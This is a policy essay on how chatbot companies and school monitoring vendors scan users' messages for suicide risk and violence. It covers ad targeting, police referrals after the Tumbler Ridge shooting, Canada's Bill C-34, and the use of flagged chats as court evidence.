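| Ordinary conversations help choose ads | Announced policy at Meta and OpenAI |
| Predicted age keeps ads out of teenagers' accounts | Stated policy at OpenAI |
| Signs of distress keep ads out of a conversation | Stated policy at OpenAI; unclear whether it uses the safety classifiers |
| A sensitive conversation shapes ads in later ones | Possible; OpenAI's rules are unclear |
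| Ad software learns to exploit distress | Possible; no known chatbot case |
| A safety flag selects an ad | Possible; no known case |

There is no public evidence that a chatbot company has used safety flags to target ads. This is only mildly reassuring, because a safety team could pass flags to the advertising team without the data leaving the company's servers. Outsiders would have even less chance of noticing than they had with Life360, whose data went to other companies.

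Audits may not catch this use of safety data either. EU law bans platforms from using sensitive data, such as health information, to profile people for ad targeting. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) reports that auditors checking compliance at YouTube relied on the fact that advertisers could not select sensitive categories, while those at TikTok tested whether the system blocked ads with forbidden keywords. Neither check would reveal whether the ad delivery software had inferred a user's depression from harmless-looking data.

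In an August 2026 study, Emma Lurie and colleagues created 91 simulated ChatGPT accounts and collected 3,602 ads. Accounts representing poorer neighborhoods were more likely to receive ads, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. The odds of receiving ads fell by about 2% for every $1,000 increase in median household income, so a $30,000 difference would cut them by around 45%. The researchers could not tell why, and they compared accounts by income and race rather than by distress.

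Researchers could use the same method to test whether disclosing distress affects the ads users see. They could have some accounts describe a personal crisis in one conversation, then have all the accounts ask about holidays in the next. If the two groups saw different ads, the description of the crisis would have affected the targeting, but the experiment could not show whether the cause was a safety flag or the conversation itself.

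## Earlier software that read messages for signs of self-harm or violence

American schools and Facebook were scanning people's writing for signs of suicide risk years before OpenAI did. Their systems are the closest precedents for chatbot monitoring because they also use software to interpret what somebody wrote, and an employee may then decide whether to involve a counselor, a parent or the police.

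### How schools scan students' accounts

Gaggle, one of several companies that sell monitoring software to schools, covers about 6 million students in roughly 1,500 districts. *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025) describes how it works. A machine-learning program reads what students write or search for on a school laptop at any hour, and on their own devices when they log in to a school account. If it detects possible suicide risk, self-harm, bullying or violence, it sends a screenshot to Gaggle's reviewers. They alert the school if the problem might be serious and phone school officials if the danger seems imminent. If nobody answers, which is rare, Gaggle may ask police for a welfare check, a visit to see whether the student is safe.

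GoGuardian's Beacon sends administrators different alerts depending on how urgent a situation seems. Districts often rely on local police to check on students after hours, according to The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*. LA School Report described an arrangement in which school police automatically received the online activity of students GoGuardian had flagged, including at night and on weekends.

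*School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) compared the websites of 14 vendors. Twelve offered round-the-clock monitoring outside school, but only six mentioned human reviewers. Four gave each student a "wellness" or "risk" score, which turns separate alerts into a lasting judgment about the student. The paper listed Gaggle as having no review team, which conflicts with Bryan and Lurye's account, so a vendor's website may be a poor guide to what the vendor does.

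Gaggle let anyone with a link open its screenshots so that staff could respond quickly from their phones at night. The school district in Vancouver, Washington, accidentally gave reporters links to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents, including poems, college essays and role-play sessions with AI chatbots. This was a data breach rather than function creep, but it resulted from a feature meant to help students faster. Gaggle now requires a login after 72 hours.

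### False alarms

The best public figures on false alarms come from Lawrence, Kansas, where Gaggle reported more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, found from the district's records that school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 from homework. One student said Gaggle had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health." Photography students called to the principal's office over suspected nudity in their pictures used their own backups to show that the pictures were harmless. The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts.

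If about a third of Gaggle's alerts were correct, its precision was much higher than that of the unreviewed flags in the invented chatbot example. One reason is that distress and bullying are far more common than plans for murder. An alert could also count as a real issue even if no one was in immediate danger. Lawrence officials said the technology had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, which would be a small share of 1,200 incidents. No one can tell from the records how many students in danger it missed.

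Between October 2023 and October 2024, alerts flagged nearly 2,200 students in Vancouver, about 10% of enrollment. At the district's arts school the share was about one in four, perhaps because its students write more fiction and poetry. One student there had to see the principal about a short story with a mildly violent scene. A counselor at another school welcomed such meetings as a chance to get to know students.

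### When alerts lead to police or punishment

Some alerts have much harsher results than a meeting at school. In Polk County, Florida, the school safety program received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, which led to 72 cases of involuntary hospitalization, or about one for every seven alerts. These took place under the state's Baker Act, which lets authorities require a mental health evaluation of someone who poses a risk to themselves or others. The district has more than 100,000 students, so the program probably saw only the most serious alerts. Some of these hospitalizations may have saved lives, but Sam Boyd, a lawyer with the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic and damaging.

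In August 2023, a 13-year-old in Tennessee was chatting with classmates who had teased her about her tan by calling her Mexican. When one asked about her plans, she wrote, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's." Gaggle's software flagged the message, and police arrested her that morning. According to her mother, they strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. A court ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Tennessee had passed a law that year requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to police immediately. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school had not used the product as intended and that he wished the school had treated the message as "a teachable moment."

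Schools can also punish students for messages they never sent. *Public Schools' Eye of Sauron* (Dunn, 2026) describes a student in Marana, Arizona, who was at home drafting an email to his teacher about a bad grade. He typed a joke about shooting up the school, read it aloud to his mother and deleted it. The principal phoned within the hour, and the school suspended him. His family sued, and the case is before a state trial court.

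Surveys by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group that criticizes this monitoring, suggest that such outcomes are fairly widespread. In CDT's *Hidden Harms* (2022), 78% of teachers at schools with monitoring software said it had flagged students for discipline, while 54% said it had led to a referral to a counselor or another qualified adult. Forty-four percent knew of police contacting students because of the monitoring. These are percentages of teachers who knew of at least one case, not of flagged students, so a single arrest at a large school could lead dozens of teachers to answer yes.

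Police contact seems to have become less common. CDT's *Out of Step* (2025), which surveyed 1,006 teachers and 1,316 students, found that the share of teachers reporting it fell from 38% in 2023 to 24% in 2024. The following year's survey, *Hand in Hand*, found that the consequences of monitoring had largely stabilized or slightly decreased.

### Whether school monitoring saves lives

The vendor GoGuardian says its Beacon software has protected nearly 20,000 students from physical harm since 2020, and that counties using it have 26% lower youth suicide rates. Another vendor, Gaggle, used its own measure to claim that it saved 5,790 students' lives between 2018 and 2023, according to the digital rights group EFF.

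Documents in MuckRock's *Gaggle audits by Kansas' USD 497* show that Gaggle has also promoted a survey in which users estimated that their safety software had prevented a median of one suicide per 200 students over two years. For Gaggle's 6 million students, that would mean 30,000 prevented suicides in two years, about five times the number of lives Gaggle claimed to have saved in a longer period. School officials can't know which students would have died without an alert, so they may be counting every frightening message as a prevented death.

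GoGuardian's county comparison has a different weakness. Counties that buy the software may be richer or have more counselors, and could have had fewer suicides without it. In Neosho, Missouri, an average of two students a year died by suicide before the district adopted Beacon, and GoGuardian credits its efforts with reducing the number to zero. If deaths occurred independently at the old rate, the chance of a year with none would be e^−2, or about 14%. Several such years in a row would be hard to explain by chance. But a district is most likely to buy the software after unusually bad years, and the number would probably have fallen afterward anyway.

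Counselors offer better evidence that alerts sometimes identify students who need help. One counselor in Vancouver received three or four alerts a month and said families often had not known about the problem. In a district near Seattle, a middle school student who was possibly being trafficked used Gaggle to communicate with staff, knowing that somebody would read the messages. A former superintendent said this was the student's way of asking for help.

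Independent research has not established whether this software reduces deaths. A 2023 study by the research organization RAND found only "scant evidence" of benefits or risks. In an essay for Time, the RAND researchers wrote that nobody had studied how many at-risk students the programs failed to flag, or documented what happened to students after an alert.

A large trial that randomly chose which districts got the software first could provide much better evidence. If 10 in 100,000 students die by suicide each year and monitoring cuts this by 26%, the trial would need around 2 million student-years in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, and somewhat more to allow for differences between districts. One company covers 6 million students, so a trial of this size is feasible for the industry.

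The trial should also test for harm. An Oklahoma student told Bryan and Lurye that after learning about Gaggle she stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period. The Vancouver counselor said students find workarounds once they know the software is flagging them. If suicidal students do the same, a district could see fewer alerts without any students being safer.

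### Facebook and Samaritans Radar

In 2017 Facebook began using pattern recognition to find posts and live videos in which someone might be expressing suicidal thoughts. It had launched live video the year before, and some people had broadcast their suicides. Users could already report worrying posts, and the new software sent the posts it found through the same process. A trained employee reviewed each case and could show the person helpline numbers or suggest contacting a friend. If the danger seemed imminent, Facebook might contact local authorities (Facebook, 2018). The possible responses stayed the same, but people could now come to Facebook's attention even if none of their friends were worried.

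*Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017), Facebook's launch statement for its suicide-detection program, reported more than 100 welfare checks in the previous month. A year later, Mark Zuckerberg said the company had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in the past year, or nearly ten a day. Facebook would not say how many of these were real emergencies, according to MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018). A *New York Times* review of four police reports, summarized by Advisory Board (2019), suggested that the program did not always work as intended, but four reports are too few to give an error rate.

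The consequences of a check also depend on the country. After a Facebook alert, police in Mumbai reportedly visited a young man at home, and Indian law allowed them to authorize involuntary psychiatric treatment, according to *AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance*. Facebook could send similar alerts to two police forces without knowing how either would respond.

Facebook left the European Union out of the program. In 2017 it cited "sensitivities" that it declined to discuss (Fortune, 2017). It later cited data protection law, which restricts the collection of health details. This is evidence that a law can keep such a system from starting, but not that it would stop someone from reusing the flags of a system already running.

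In October 2014 the British charity Samaritans launched Samaritans Radar, an app that let anyone sign up for email alerts when someone they followed on Twitter posted a phrase that suggested distress, such as "tired of being alone." The app did not tell the person who had written the post. Although the posts were already public, critics pointed out that a stalker or bully could use the alerts to learn when a victim was most vulnerable. Samaritans suspended the app within days. OpenAI's trusted contact feature avoids this problem by letting users choose who receives alerts about them.

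### New purposes and harsher consequences

Most of the troubling school cases involved harsher consequences rather than new purposes for the software. An involuntary psychiatric examination is still a response to suicide risk, and the Tennessee arrest was a response to an apparent threat.

| Change | What was new | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Police receive after-hours alerts | Recipient and consequence | Scanning continues when school staff are off duty |
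| Florida students undergo involuntary examinations | Consequence | State law gives authorities the power |
| Tennessee police arrest a student over a joke | Consequence | State law requires schools to report threats |
| Schools search for cheating with AI | Purpose and target category | Students began using chatbots |
| Facebook scans posts that nobody reported | Population | Suicides on live video |

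Disciplinary use is harder to classify as function creep. In CDT's 2022 survey, 70% of teachers at schools with monitoring said its purpose was to find violations of disciplinary policy, and only 47% said it was to identify mental health crises. Marana warned students that it scanned their email for "objectionable content" and might punish them, so discipline was part of that system's proper activity, even if few students would have expected it to cover a deleted draft. If a district told parents it was buying suicide prevention software and then used the alerts to give detentions, that would be function creep.

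The clearest new purpose is catching students who cheat with AI. In the 2024 survey, 37% of teachers said their school used activity monitoring for this, and another 26% weren't sure. Schools that installed monitoring before students had chatbots cannot have bought it for that purpose, and cheating doesn't put anyone in danger. In CDT's 2025 survey, some respondents reported that immigration officers had contacted students over something the monitoring had found. Use in immigration enforcement would be a far more serious change, though the survey doesn't establish how the officers got the information.

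Police became involved partly because of staffing. A counselor may not see a message from Saturday night until Monday, while police can respond at once. In 2024, 42% of teachers at monitored schools said monitoring continued outside school hours, and 23% said that police or other public safety officials received after-hours alerts. One parent told CDT that the authorities contacted police about her son before they told her, according to LAist.

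School administrators have turned to this software partly because they lack money and staff, according to RAND's *Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide* (2024). Vancouver's three-year Gaggle contract cost $328,036, roughly the price of one extra counselor. The software produces more alerts but adds no staff to respond to them. Fear of liability adds to the pressure on schools, because if they ignore a flagged threat, there is a record that they were warned.

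Some schools have scaled back or ended these practices. The share of teachers who said that after-hours alerts went to public safety officials fell by nine percentage points between 2023 and 2024, while the share naming other school staff rose by five points. In Durham, North Carolina, the school board voted in 2023 to stop using Gaggle after hearing that an alert about self-harm had outed an LGBTQ+ student to an unsupportive family.

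Administrators in the Lawrence school district had agreed to exempt student journalists from Gaggle, but nine current and former students allege in a lawsuit that the district never honored the exemption. During the case, the district switched to a competitor, ManagedMethods, without announcing it. The superintendent said the switch would save about $35,000 that year, according to Kansas Reflector's *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit*. O'Daffer and colleagues listed ManagedMethods as having no human review team. Their conflicting entry for Gaggle makes that listing uncertain, but if it is right, the district may have given up a layer of human review, which would be a safeguard rollback.

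Students at the school newspaper waited months for records about the switch. A federal judge ordered the district to release the records and pay more than $113,000 in legal fees (Schneider, 2026, *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*). The jury trial over the monitoring itself is due to begin in January 2027.

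## When chatbot companies report users to the police

Closing an account is the strongest penalty OpenAI's reviewers can impose for breaking the company's rules, but it may do little to stop somebody who is planning to hurt people. In August 2025 OpenAI disclosed that it might also tell the police about users who threatened others. It said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

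Reviewers were considering police referrals by June 2025, when they decided against one for a user who later killed eight people.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

OpenAI's software flagged the user's account over conversations that described gun violence. Some employees thought the messages pointed to a real attack and urged the company to alert Canadian police, according to Giansante's *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap*. OpenAI closed the account without telling anyone. O’Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, later explained in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, that reviewers had considered both whether the user had broken the rules and whether to contact the police, but had not found "credible and imminent planning."

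On February 10, 2026, the user, then 18, shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, only after the attack. When the attacker's name became public, the company discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

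OpenAI said it had been wary of "over-enforcement," which could harm young people if, for example, police turned up at their door unannounced. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026) called this concern "not entirely unreasonable" but argued that a company should not decide the matter alone. The school cases support the concern, since some students flagged by monitoring software ended up in a cell or a psychiatric ward.

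David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said the attack could have been prevented. This is hard for outsiders to judge. When BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* appeared in March 2026, OpenAI had not shared the conversations with the public or the Canadian government. Officers might have found weapons and a teenager in crisis, or they might have talked to her briefly and left.

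Hindsight also makes the decision look easier than it was. The public knows about this account because of what its owner did eight months later. OpenAI has not said how many of the similar accounts it closed in 2025 belonged to people who never hurt anyone, and without that number nobody can tell how strong a warning the messages were.

### How OpenAI's test changed

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa on February 24 and said afterward that they were disappointed. The justice minister, Sean Fraser, said the government would regulate AI companies if OpenAI did not make changes. O'Leary's letter followed two days later and said the company had made its criteria "more flexible," because someone planning violence may not mention the target, means or timing to ChatGPT. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account it closed in June 2025.

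OpenAI changed how it applies the test more than it changed the wording. O'Leary described the old test as a search for "credible and imminent planning" and the new one as a search for "an imminent and credible risk." In its April 2026 statement, OpenAI said it notifies police of "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others." But Geist's *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* quotes almost the same phrase, "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others," as the standard the company had applied to the Tumbler Ridge account. The main difference is that reviewers can now infer a risk without seeing the outline of a plan.

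That gives them much more room for judgment. The former employee's message about a boss who leaves by the back door at six contains a target and a time. A user who writes for weeks about hating his classmates and admiring past attackers may mention neither, yet he could now be the stronger candidate for referral. The word "imminent" has also become looser in practice. OpenAI says it would now report an account that it closed almost eight months before the attack. A risk can look imminent in June even if nothing happens until February, but a reviewer who applied the word strictly would probably wait for some sign of a date.

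It is unclear how much of this change the Canadian government brought about. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun working with outside experts on the criteria "several months ago," so at least some of that work would predate the killings. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reported that the company did not answer repeated questions about the date. If OpenAI loosened the test before February, it apparently didn't recheck the accounts it had already closed, or it would have found the shooter's.

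In response to the pressure, OpenAI promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, improve its detection of banned users who return, keep strengthening its referral criteria and periodically assess the thresholds of its automated systems. A direct contact makes each referral easier, so it may increase the number of referrals even if the criteria stay the same. Lowering the automated thresholds would have a similar effect by sending reviewers more conversations.

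Solomon then made a more unusual request, that OpenAI review previously flagged cases under the new criteria and report any that met them to the RCMP. He said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had agreed to this in a video call. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the call but did not specifically confirm the agreement. Such a review is possible only because the company keeps old flags. It could lead police to contact a user months after reviewers had decided that the user posed no imminent danger, even if the user had written nothing since.

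### Referrals, reports and requests

OpenAI has several kinds of contact with the authorities that are easy to confuse. The company chooses whether to refer cases of possible violence, but it must report apparent child abuse material. In the other cases, a government agency asks OpenAI for a user's data.

| Kind of contact | Who starts it | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
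|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Referrals over possible violence | OpenAI | Not published | Not published | Over 200 |
| Child-safety reports | OpenAI, under a legal duty | – | 126,597 | – |
| Non-content requests | Government | 224 | 620 | – |
| Content requests | Government | 75 | 146 | – |
| Emergency requests | Government | 10 | 28 | – |

(A dash marks a figure outside the periods compared here.)

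The figures for early 2026 come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* gives those for late 2025 and defines the terms. A non-content request, usually a subpoena, is for details such as a name, email address or payment record. A content request, such as a search warrant, is for what the user typed or uploaded and what the system produced. In an emergency request, police ask OpenAI to disclose data because somebody may be about to die or suffer serious injury, and the company decides whether to disclose it.

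In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 146 of 224 non-content requests, 62 of 75 content requests and one of 10 emergency requests. Police had a warrant for the content requests, about 83% of which succeeded. OpenAI's report doesn't explain the refusals, so it is unclear whether the company was protecting its users or the requests were badly prepared. These figures exclude national security requests. US law lets the company report those only as a range, which was 0 to 249.

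Growth in users probably explains some of the increase in requests. Altman said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, and OpenAI put its total at 1.2 billion in September 2026. That is a rise of about 50% over nearly a year, so the rise between the two half-years in the table was probably smaller. Even if requests had also grown by 50%, non-content requests would have risen from 224 to 336, content requests from 75 to about 113, and emergency requests from 10 to 15, but they actually rose to 620, 146 and 28.

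Governments therefore seem to be asking for data more often per user, most clearly for non-content requests. Detectives may have learned that suspects use chatbots, and people may be telling chatbots more. OpenAI's own reports could also lead to requests, because an officer who receives a referral or a child-safety report may return with a warrant for the rest of the account. The emergency figures are too small to conclude much from.

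OpenAI has published referral figures for only one quarter, so there is no comparable trend, and nobody outside the company can tell how much the looser criteria changed the number of referrals. Two hundred referrals would be about one for every six million weekly users. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, pointed out that the company did not say which countries or agencies received them, how many concerned a specific person, or how many led to an arrest. OpenAI has not promised to include these details in the safety report it plans for early 2027.

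### What happened after two referrals

OpenAI said its referrals were helping to disrupt "violent plots" and linked to news reports of two cases. In one, police in Brazil arrested a 36-year-old farmer and accused him of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. Those dates put the arrest in June, so this referral was probably not one of the 200 from the third quarter.

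The farmer's lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators lacked potentially crucial context. A message that reads like a plan may be less alarming if the chatbot had just proposed a crime story, or more alarming if it had tried to talk the user out of violence. OpenAI's reviewers assessed the risk, but the information passed through two governments before local police acted on it.

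Anthropic's referral of a woman in Florida has led to a criminal charge. According to the arrest report described in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026), she told Claude on September 26, 2026, that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and wrote the next day that she had a new gun. Investigators said Anthropic's system looks for key phrases and potentially threatening content. It sent her statements to human reviewers, who reported them to law enforcement.

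Deputies arrested her at home without incident. Prosecutors filed a felony charge on September 30 under a state law against written or electronic threats of a mass shooting or terrorism, and the court scheduled her arraignment for November 2. The charge is an allegation, not a finding of guilt. According to the sheriff, she said she uses AI like a "diary."

The sheriff's office had good reason to act quickly on a report that somebody with a new gun had said she would attack the office. But the alleged offense here is the message itself, not a separate crime that a chat led police to, such as possession of an illegal weapon. A court may have to decide whether a person who writes such a message to a chatbot has threatened anyone. If it decides that she has, a safety system that looks for violent statements will also be detecting crimes, because some of those statements will be crimes.

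Anthropic's privacy policy, in force since September 10, allows the company to share personal data with law enforcement if it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property." This is broader than OpenAI's published test because it covers damage to property and doesn't require the harm to be imminent. "Any person" could also include the user, whereas OpenAI's April statement reserves its police test for harm to others. The policy only describes what Anthropic is allowed to do, and the company's reviewers may apply a stricter test in practice.

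### The case for a duty to report

Families of Tumbler Ridge victims have sued OpenAI, and Canadian officials have argued that companies should not decide for themselves when to call the police. Eby called OpenAI's new commitments "cold comfort" and asked for a national minimum threshold for reporting. Canada's privacy law does not require companies to report troubling behavior, so OpenAI faced no legal penalty for not doing so.

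Danielle Giansante made the fullest argument for a duty to report, in a post for CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa. The post gives her own opinion, not necessarily the clinic's. She compared AI companies to banks, which must report transactions linked to money laundering or terrorism, and to health professionals, who must act when they have reason to think a patient poses a serious threat. She argued that if companies set their own thresholds and face no penalty for getting them wrong, they will have an incentive not to act.

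The comparison with health professionals is weaker than it looks, because a psychiatrist who fears that a patient will kill someone has usually met the patient, knows some of their history and can ask another question. An OpenAI reviewer reads text by a stranger who may be writing a novel. Banks are a closer match, since they also use software to pick out suspicious customers from millions of harmless ones. But banks report customers' transactions, whereas a chatbot company would often be reporting only what a user said.

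Giansante's argument about incentives is stronger, though a badly designed duty could reverse them. If a company could be fined for missing an attacker but never for sending police to a harmless person's home, its safest choice would be to report every doubtful case. In the invented example of the loose and strict classifiers, reviewers reported 432 more planners and 11,880 more harmless people under the loose setting, or about 28 harmless people for every extra planner. Some would accept that ratio to prevent murders, but police would still have to find time for all the visits and might stop taking the reports seriously.

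The law professor Michael Geist opposes lower thresholds because he thinks they would expose users to police investigations "or worse" and encourage companies to watch people more closely. He also argues that the same standard would presumably apply to the emails, text messages and stored documents that technology companies handle. He told BetaKit that people would be reluctant to have Google monitor their emails and report on them, and that he saw no significant difference with chatbots.

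Amber Mac, a technology commentator, replied that chatbots are designed to be agreeable and persuasive, which makes them dangerous "in the wrong hands." Unlike an email service, a chatbot answers its users and can encourage them. This difference is a good reason to hold companies responsible for what their chatbots say, but it is less clearly a reason to send users' words to the police, unless the chatbot has made an attack more likely and the company is trying to limit the damage.

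Geist instead proposes transparency rules that would require companies to publish their standards for escalating a case and report each year how many disclosures they make to the authorities. If the published standards turned out to be too strict, the government could develop uniform ones. He would judge OpenAI on whether it had a sound process and followed it. Publishing the standards would have spared Solomon from summoning executives to learn what they were, but it would not by itself save anyone if the threshold for escalation were poor.

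Owen and Hayes, who work on technology policy at McGill University, share his worry about surveillance and want a regulator to oversee the thresholds. They see a police report as a last resort and say better design might help a user long before one is needed.

New York University's Center on Tech Policy has proposed a more detailed compromise, summarized in the Social Science Research Council's news item *Between 998 and 911* (the title misprints 988, the crisis line's number). Companies would have to write, publish and follow a policy for dealing with signs of violence, but they would have no general duty to monitor users. Human reviewers would refer threats of serious violence to the police if they were credible, specific and imminent. Companies would keep their discretion over worrying material that is not clearly illegal, and could direct people in crisis to 988. Companies would be judged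 under the law on whether they had carried out their policies in good faith.

NYU's standard is stricter than OpenAI's current one because it requires threats to be "specific." The Tumbler Ridge account might not have met that standard, in which case OpenAI would again have had discretion over whether to report it. Supporters of a duty to report would see this as a serious gap. But the framework would have required OpenAI to publish its rule before the attack, when people could have criticized it without knowing how the case would end.

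### Canada's Bill C-34

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on June 10, 2026. It would create a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, with power over large social media and chatbot services. The bill does not require companies to report violent users to the police. According to the text of the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), it would do the following:

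- If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to kill or seriously harm someone, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by humans.
- The commission must issue guidelines on when a company should notify the RCMP, and what information it should provide.
- Companies must disclose any criteria they use for contacting police, how many notifications they made, which agencies received them and in what circumstances.

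The published version of those disclosures must leave out the circumstances of each notification and anything else about notifications that could harm an investigation. The public could learn that a company had contacted a particular police force 40 times, but only the commission could check whether the 40 cases were alike.

The guidelines would apply to content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This is a low bar, since it requires only a reasonable suspicion of a risk and does not mention imminence. The commission could still recommend notification in far fewer cases, and it would have to consider privacy and freedom of expression. Its guidelines would not be binding, but a company that ignored them and missed an attacker would struggle to defend itself publicly.

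| Standard | Must harm be imminent? | Must the threat be specific? | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2025 | Yes | Apparently, in practice | Company's own rule |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Yes, loosely applied | No | Company's own rule |
| Anthropic's privacy policy | No | No | Permission to disclose |
| NYU framework | Yes | Yes | Company policy required by law |
| Bill C-34 guidelines | Not in the bill | Not in the bill | Recommendation |

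Geist (2026), in *Everything All At Once*, welcomed the choice of transparency over mandatory reporting. In March, Geist (2026) recalled that an earlier Canadian proposal had met wide criticism for encouraging platforms to monitor users and report them quickly to police. Under Bill C-34, a review after five years must recommend whether companies should have a duty to notify the police. By then, the disclosures should have given Parliament some evidence.

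The bill might increase monitoring even without such a duty. It explicitly does not require companies to search proactively for "harmful content," which it defines to include material such as incitement to violence. But a chatbot can't interrupt a suicidal user unless some software has recognized what the user said, so the crisis rule in effect requires a company to check every message. The bill exempts private messages between people on social media from its duties but has no similar exemption for private conversations with a chatbot.

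A company could meet the crisis rule without creating a flag, because the chatbot could recognize the danger and respond. But the bill requires companies to keep all records needed to determine whether they are complying. A cautious lawyer might advise keeping a record of every interruption, and those records would be available to anyone with a warrant. The commission could reduce this risk by accepting totals or test results as proof of compliance.

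An Epoch Times article on the Canadian bill's chatbot rules argues that unclear duties, combined with penalties of up to 3% of a company's global revenue, will push companies to monitor more. The argument is plausible for detection, which the bill requires, but less persuasive for police referrals, because a company could not be penalized merely for failing to make one. Nearly a dozen US states now also require operators of "companion chatbots" to detect suicidal thoughts and direct users to help, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*.

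Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement dated October 19, lists the protection against unreasonable search and seizure among the constitutional rights the bill engages. Requiring companies to report users would raise a harder version of that issue, because a company might then be searching on the state's behalf.

By December 5, 2026, the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so it will decide which amendments pass. Police reporting does not seem to be a priority. The main disputes have been over a ban on social media accounts for children under 16 and the definition of hate speech. Geist's opening remarks to the committee, published in *Fixing the Safe Social Media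 Act* (2026), focused on the ban, online hate and the many questions left to later regulations.

Even if the bill passes early in 2027, the guidelines are unlikely to appear before 2028. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) quotes a Conservative member who said the government expected the new regulator to need 12 to 18 months or more to start work. Until then, OpenAI and Anthropic will continue to decide which Canadians to report.

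### Function creep or a better safety system?

A flag from OpenAI's monitoring for violence could once lead only to a ban, but now it can lead the company to report the user to the police, which is a much harsher consequence. Whether this is function creep depends partly on when the company began making referrals and what it had told users by then. O'Leary's letter shows that reviewers were considering referrals in June 2025, and the company explained the practice in August. Before then, some users could have assumed that a threat would only get them banned, while others would have expected any company that learned of a planned murder to call the police.

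The looser criteria are a separate change, and there is a good argument that they serve the original purpose better. If that purpose was to keep people from getting hurt, a test that required a target, a weapon and a date was a poor way to achieve it. Closing the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account enforced OpenAI's rules but didn't keep her off ChatGPT.

The opposing argument is that "imminent risk" can expand to cover milder cases, as "bullying" did. Each attack that a company fails to report creates pressure to lower the threshold for reporting, whereas a needless police visit rarely makes national news. Reviewers might therefore keep lowering the threshold without ever deciding to change their job from enforcing a company's rules to finding suspects.

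On balance, the new criteria are not a clear case of function creep. Their purpose is still to prevent violence, and OpenAI has described them openly since February 2026, while ministers, academics and the press debated them. Koops's definition fits the months before that better, if OpenAI had already loosened its test and users could not have known. It would also fit if reviewers went back over old flags without telling the people concerned, because they would be using records made under one set of rules to enforce another.

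It would be a clearer case of function creep if companies began to report users for offenses that put nobody in physical danger, such as buying drugs or working illegally. There is no public evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic does this. The second news report that OpenAI linked to was about a cyberstalking case in Florida, which may well have involved a threat of violence, but the company's count of "over 200" doesn't show which offenses it considers serious enough to report.

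## Flagged conversations as evidence in lawsuits

A company that decides not to report a user to the police may still have to hand over the user's chats in a lawsuit. In 2025 OpenAI chose not to refer the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account to the police. After the attack, survivors, victims' families and the province of British Columbia sued the company in California, and by December 2026 they were quoting her chats in court to argue that OpenAI should have acted. OpenAI didn't build its monitoring to supply evidence, but the original purpose of a record matters little in a civil case.

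### How private messages reach a courtroom

Suppose a man dies by suicide and his sister sues the company whose chatbot he had confided in. In an American federal court, his conversations could become public in four steps:

1. Once the company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, it must stop deleting records that may matter to the case. If it destroys them on purpose, the judge can let the jury assume that they would have hurt its defense.
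2. During discovery, the sister's lawyers request records that are relevant to her claims. The company can object that a request is out of proportion to the needs of the case.
3. The judge can issue a protective order, which limits who may see the records and what they may do with them. It might let only lawyers and expert witnesses read the chats.
4. When a lawyer quotes the chats in a court filing, the public can normally read the filing. A side that wants to seal the passage, or keep it secret, has to justify doing so.

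The fourth step follows from a long tradition of open courts. *Order on Sealing and Other Pending Motions* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in a copyright suit against Anthropic, begins its legal standard with "The public enjoys the right to know." The judge can weigh the dead man's privacy at each step, but does not have to ask whether he expected anyone to use his messages this way.

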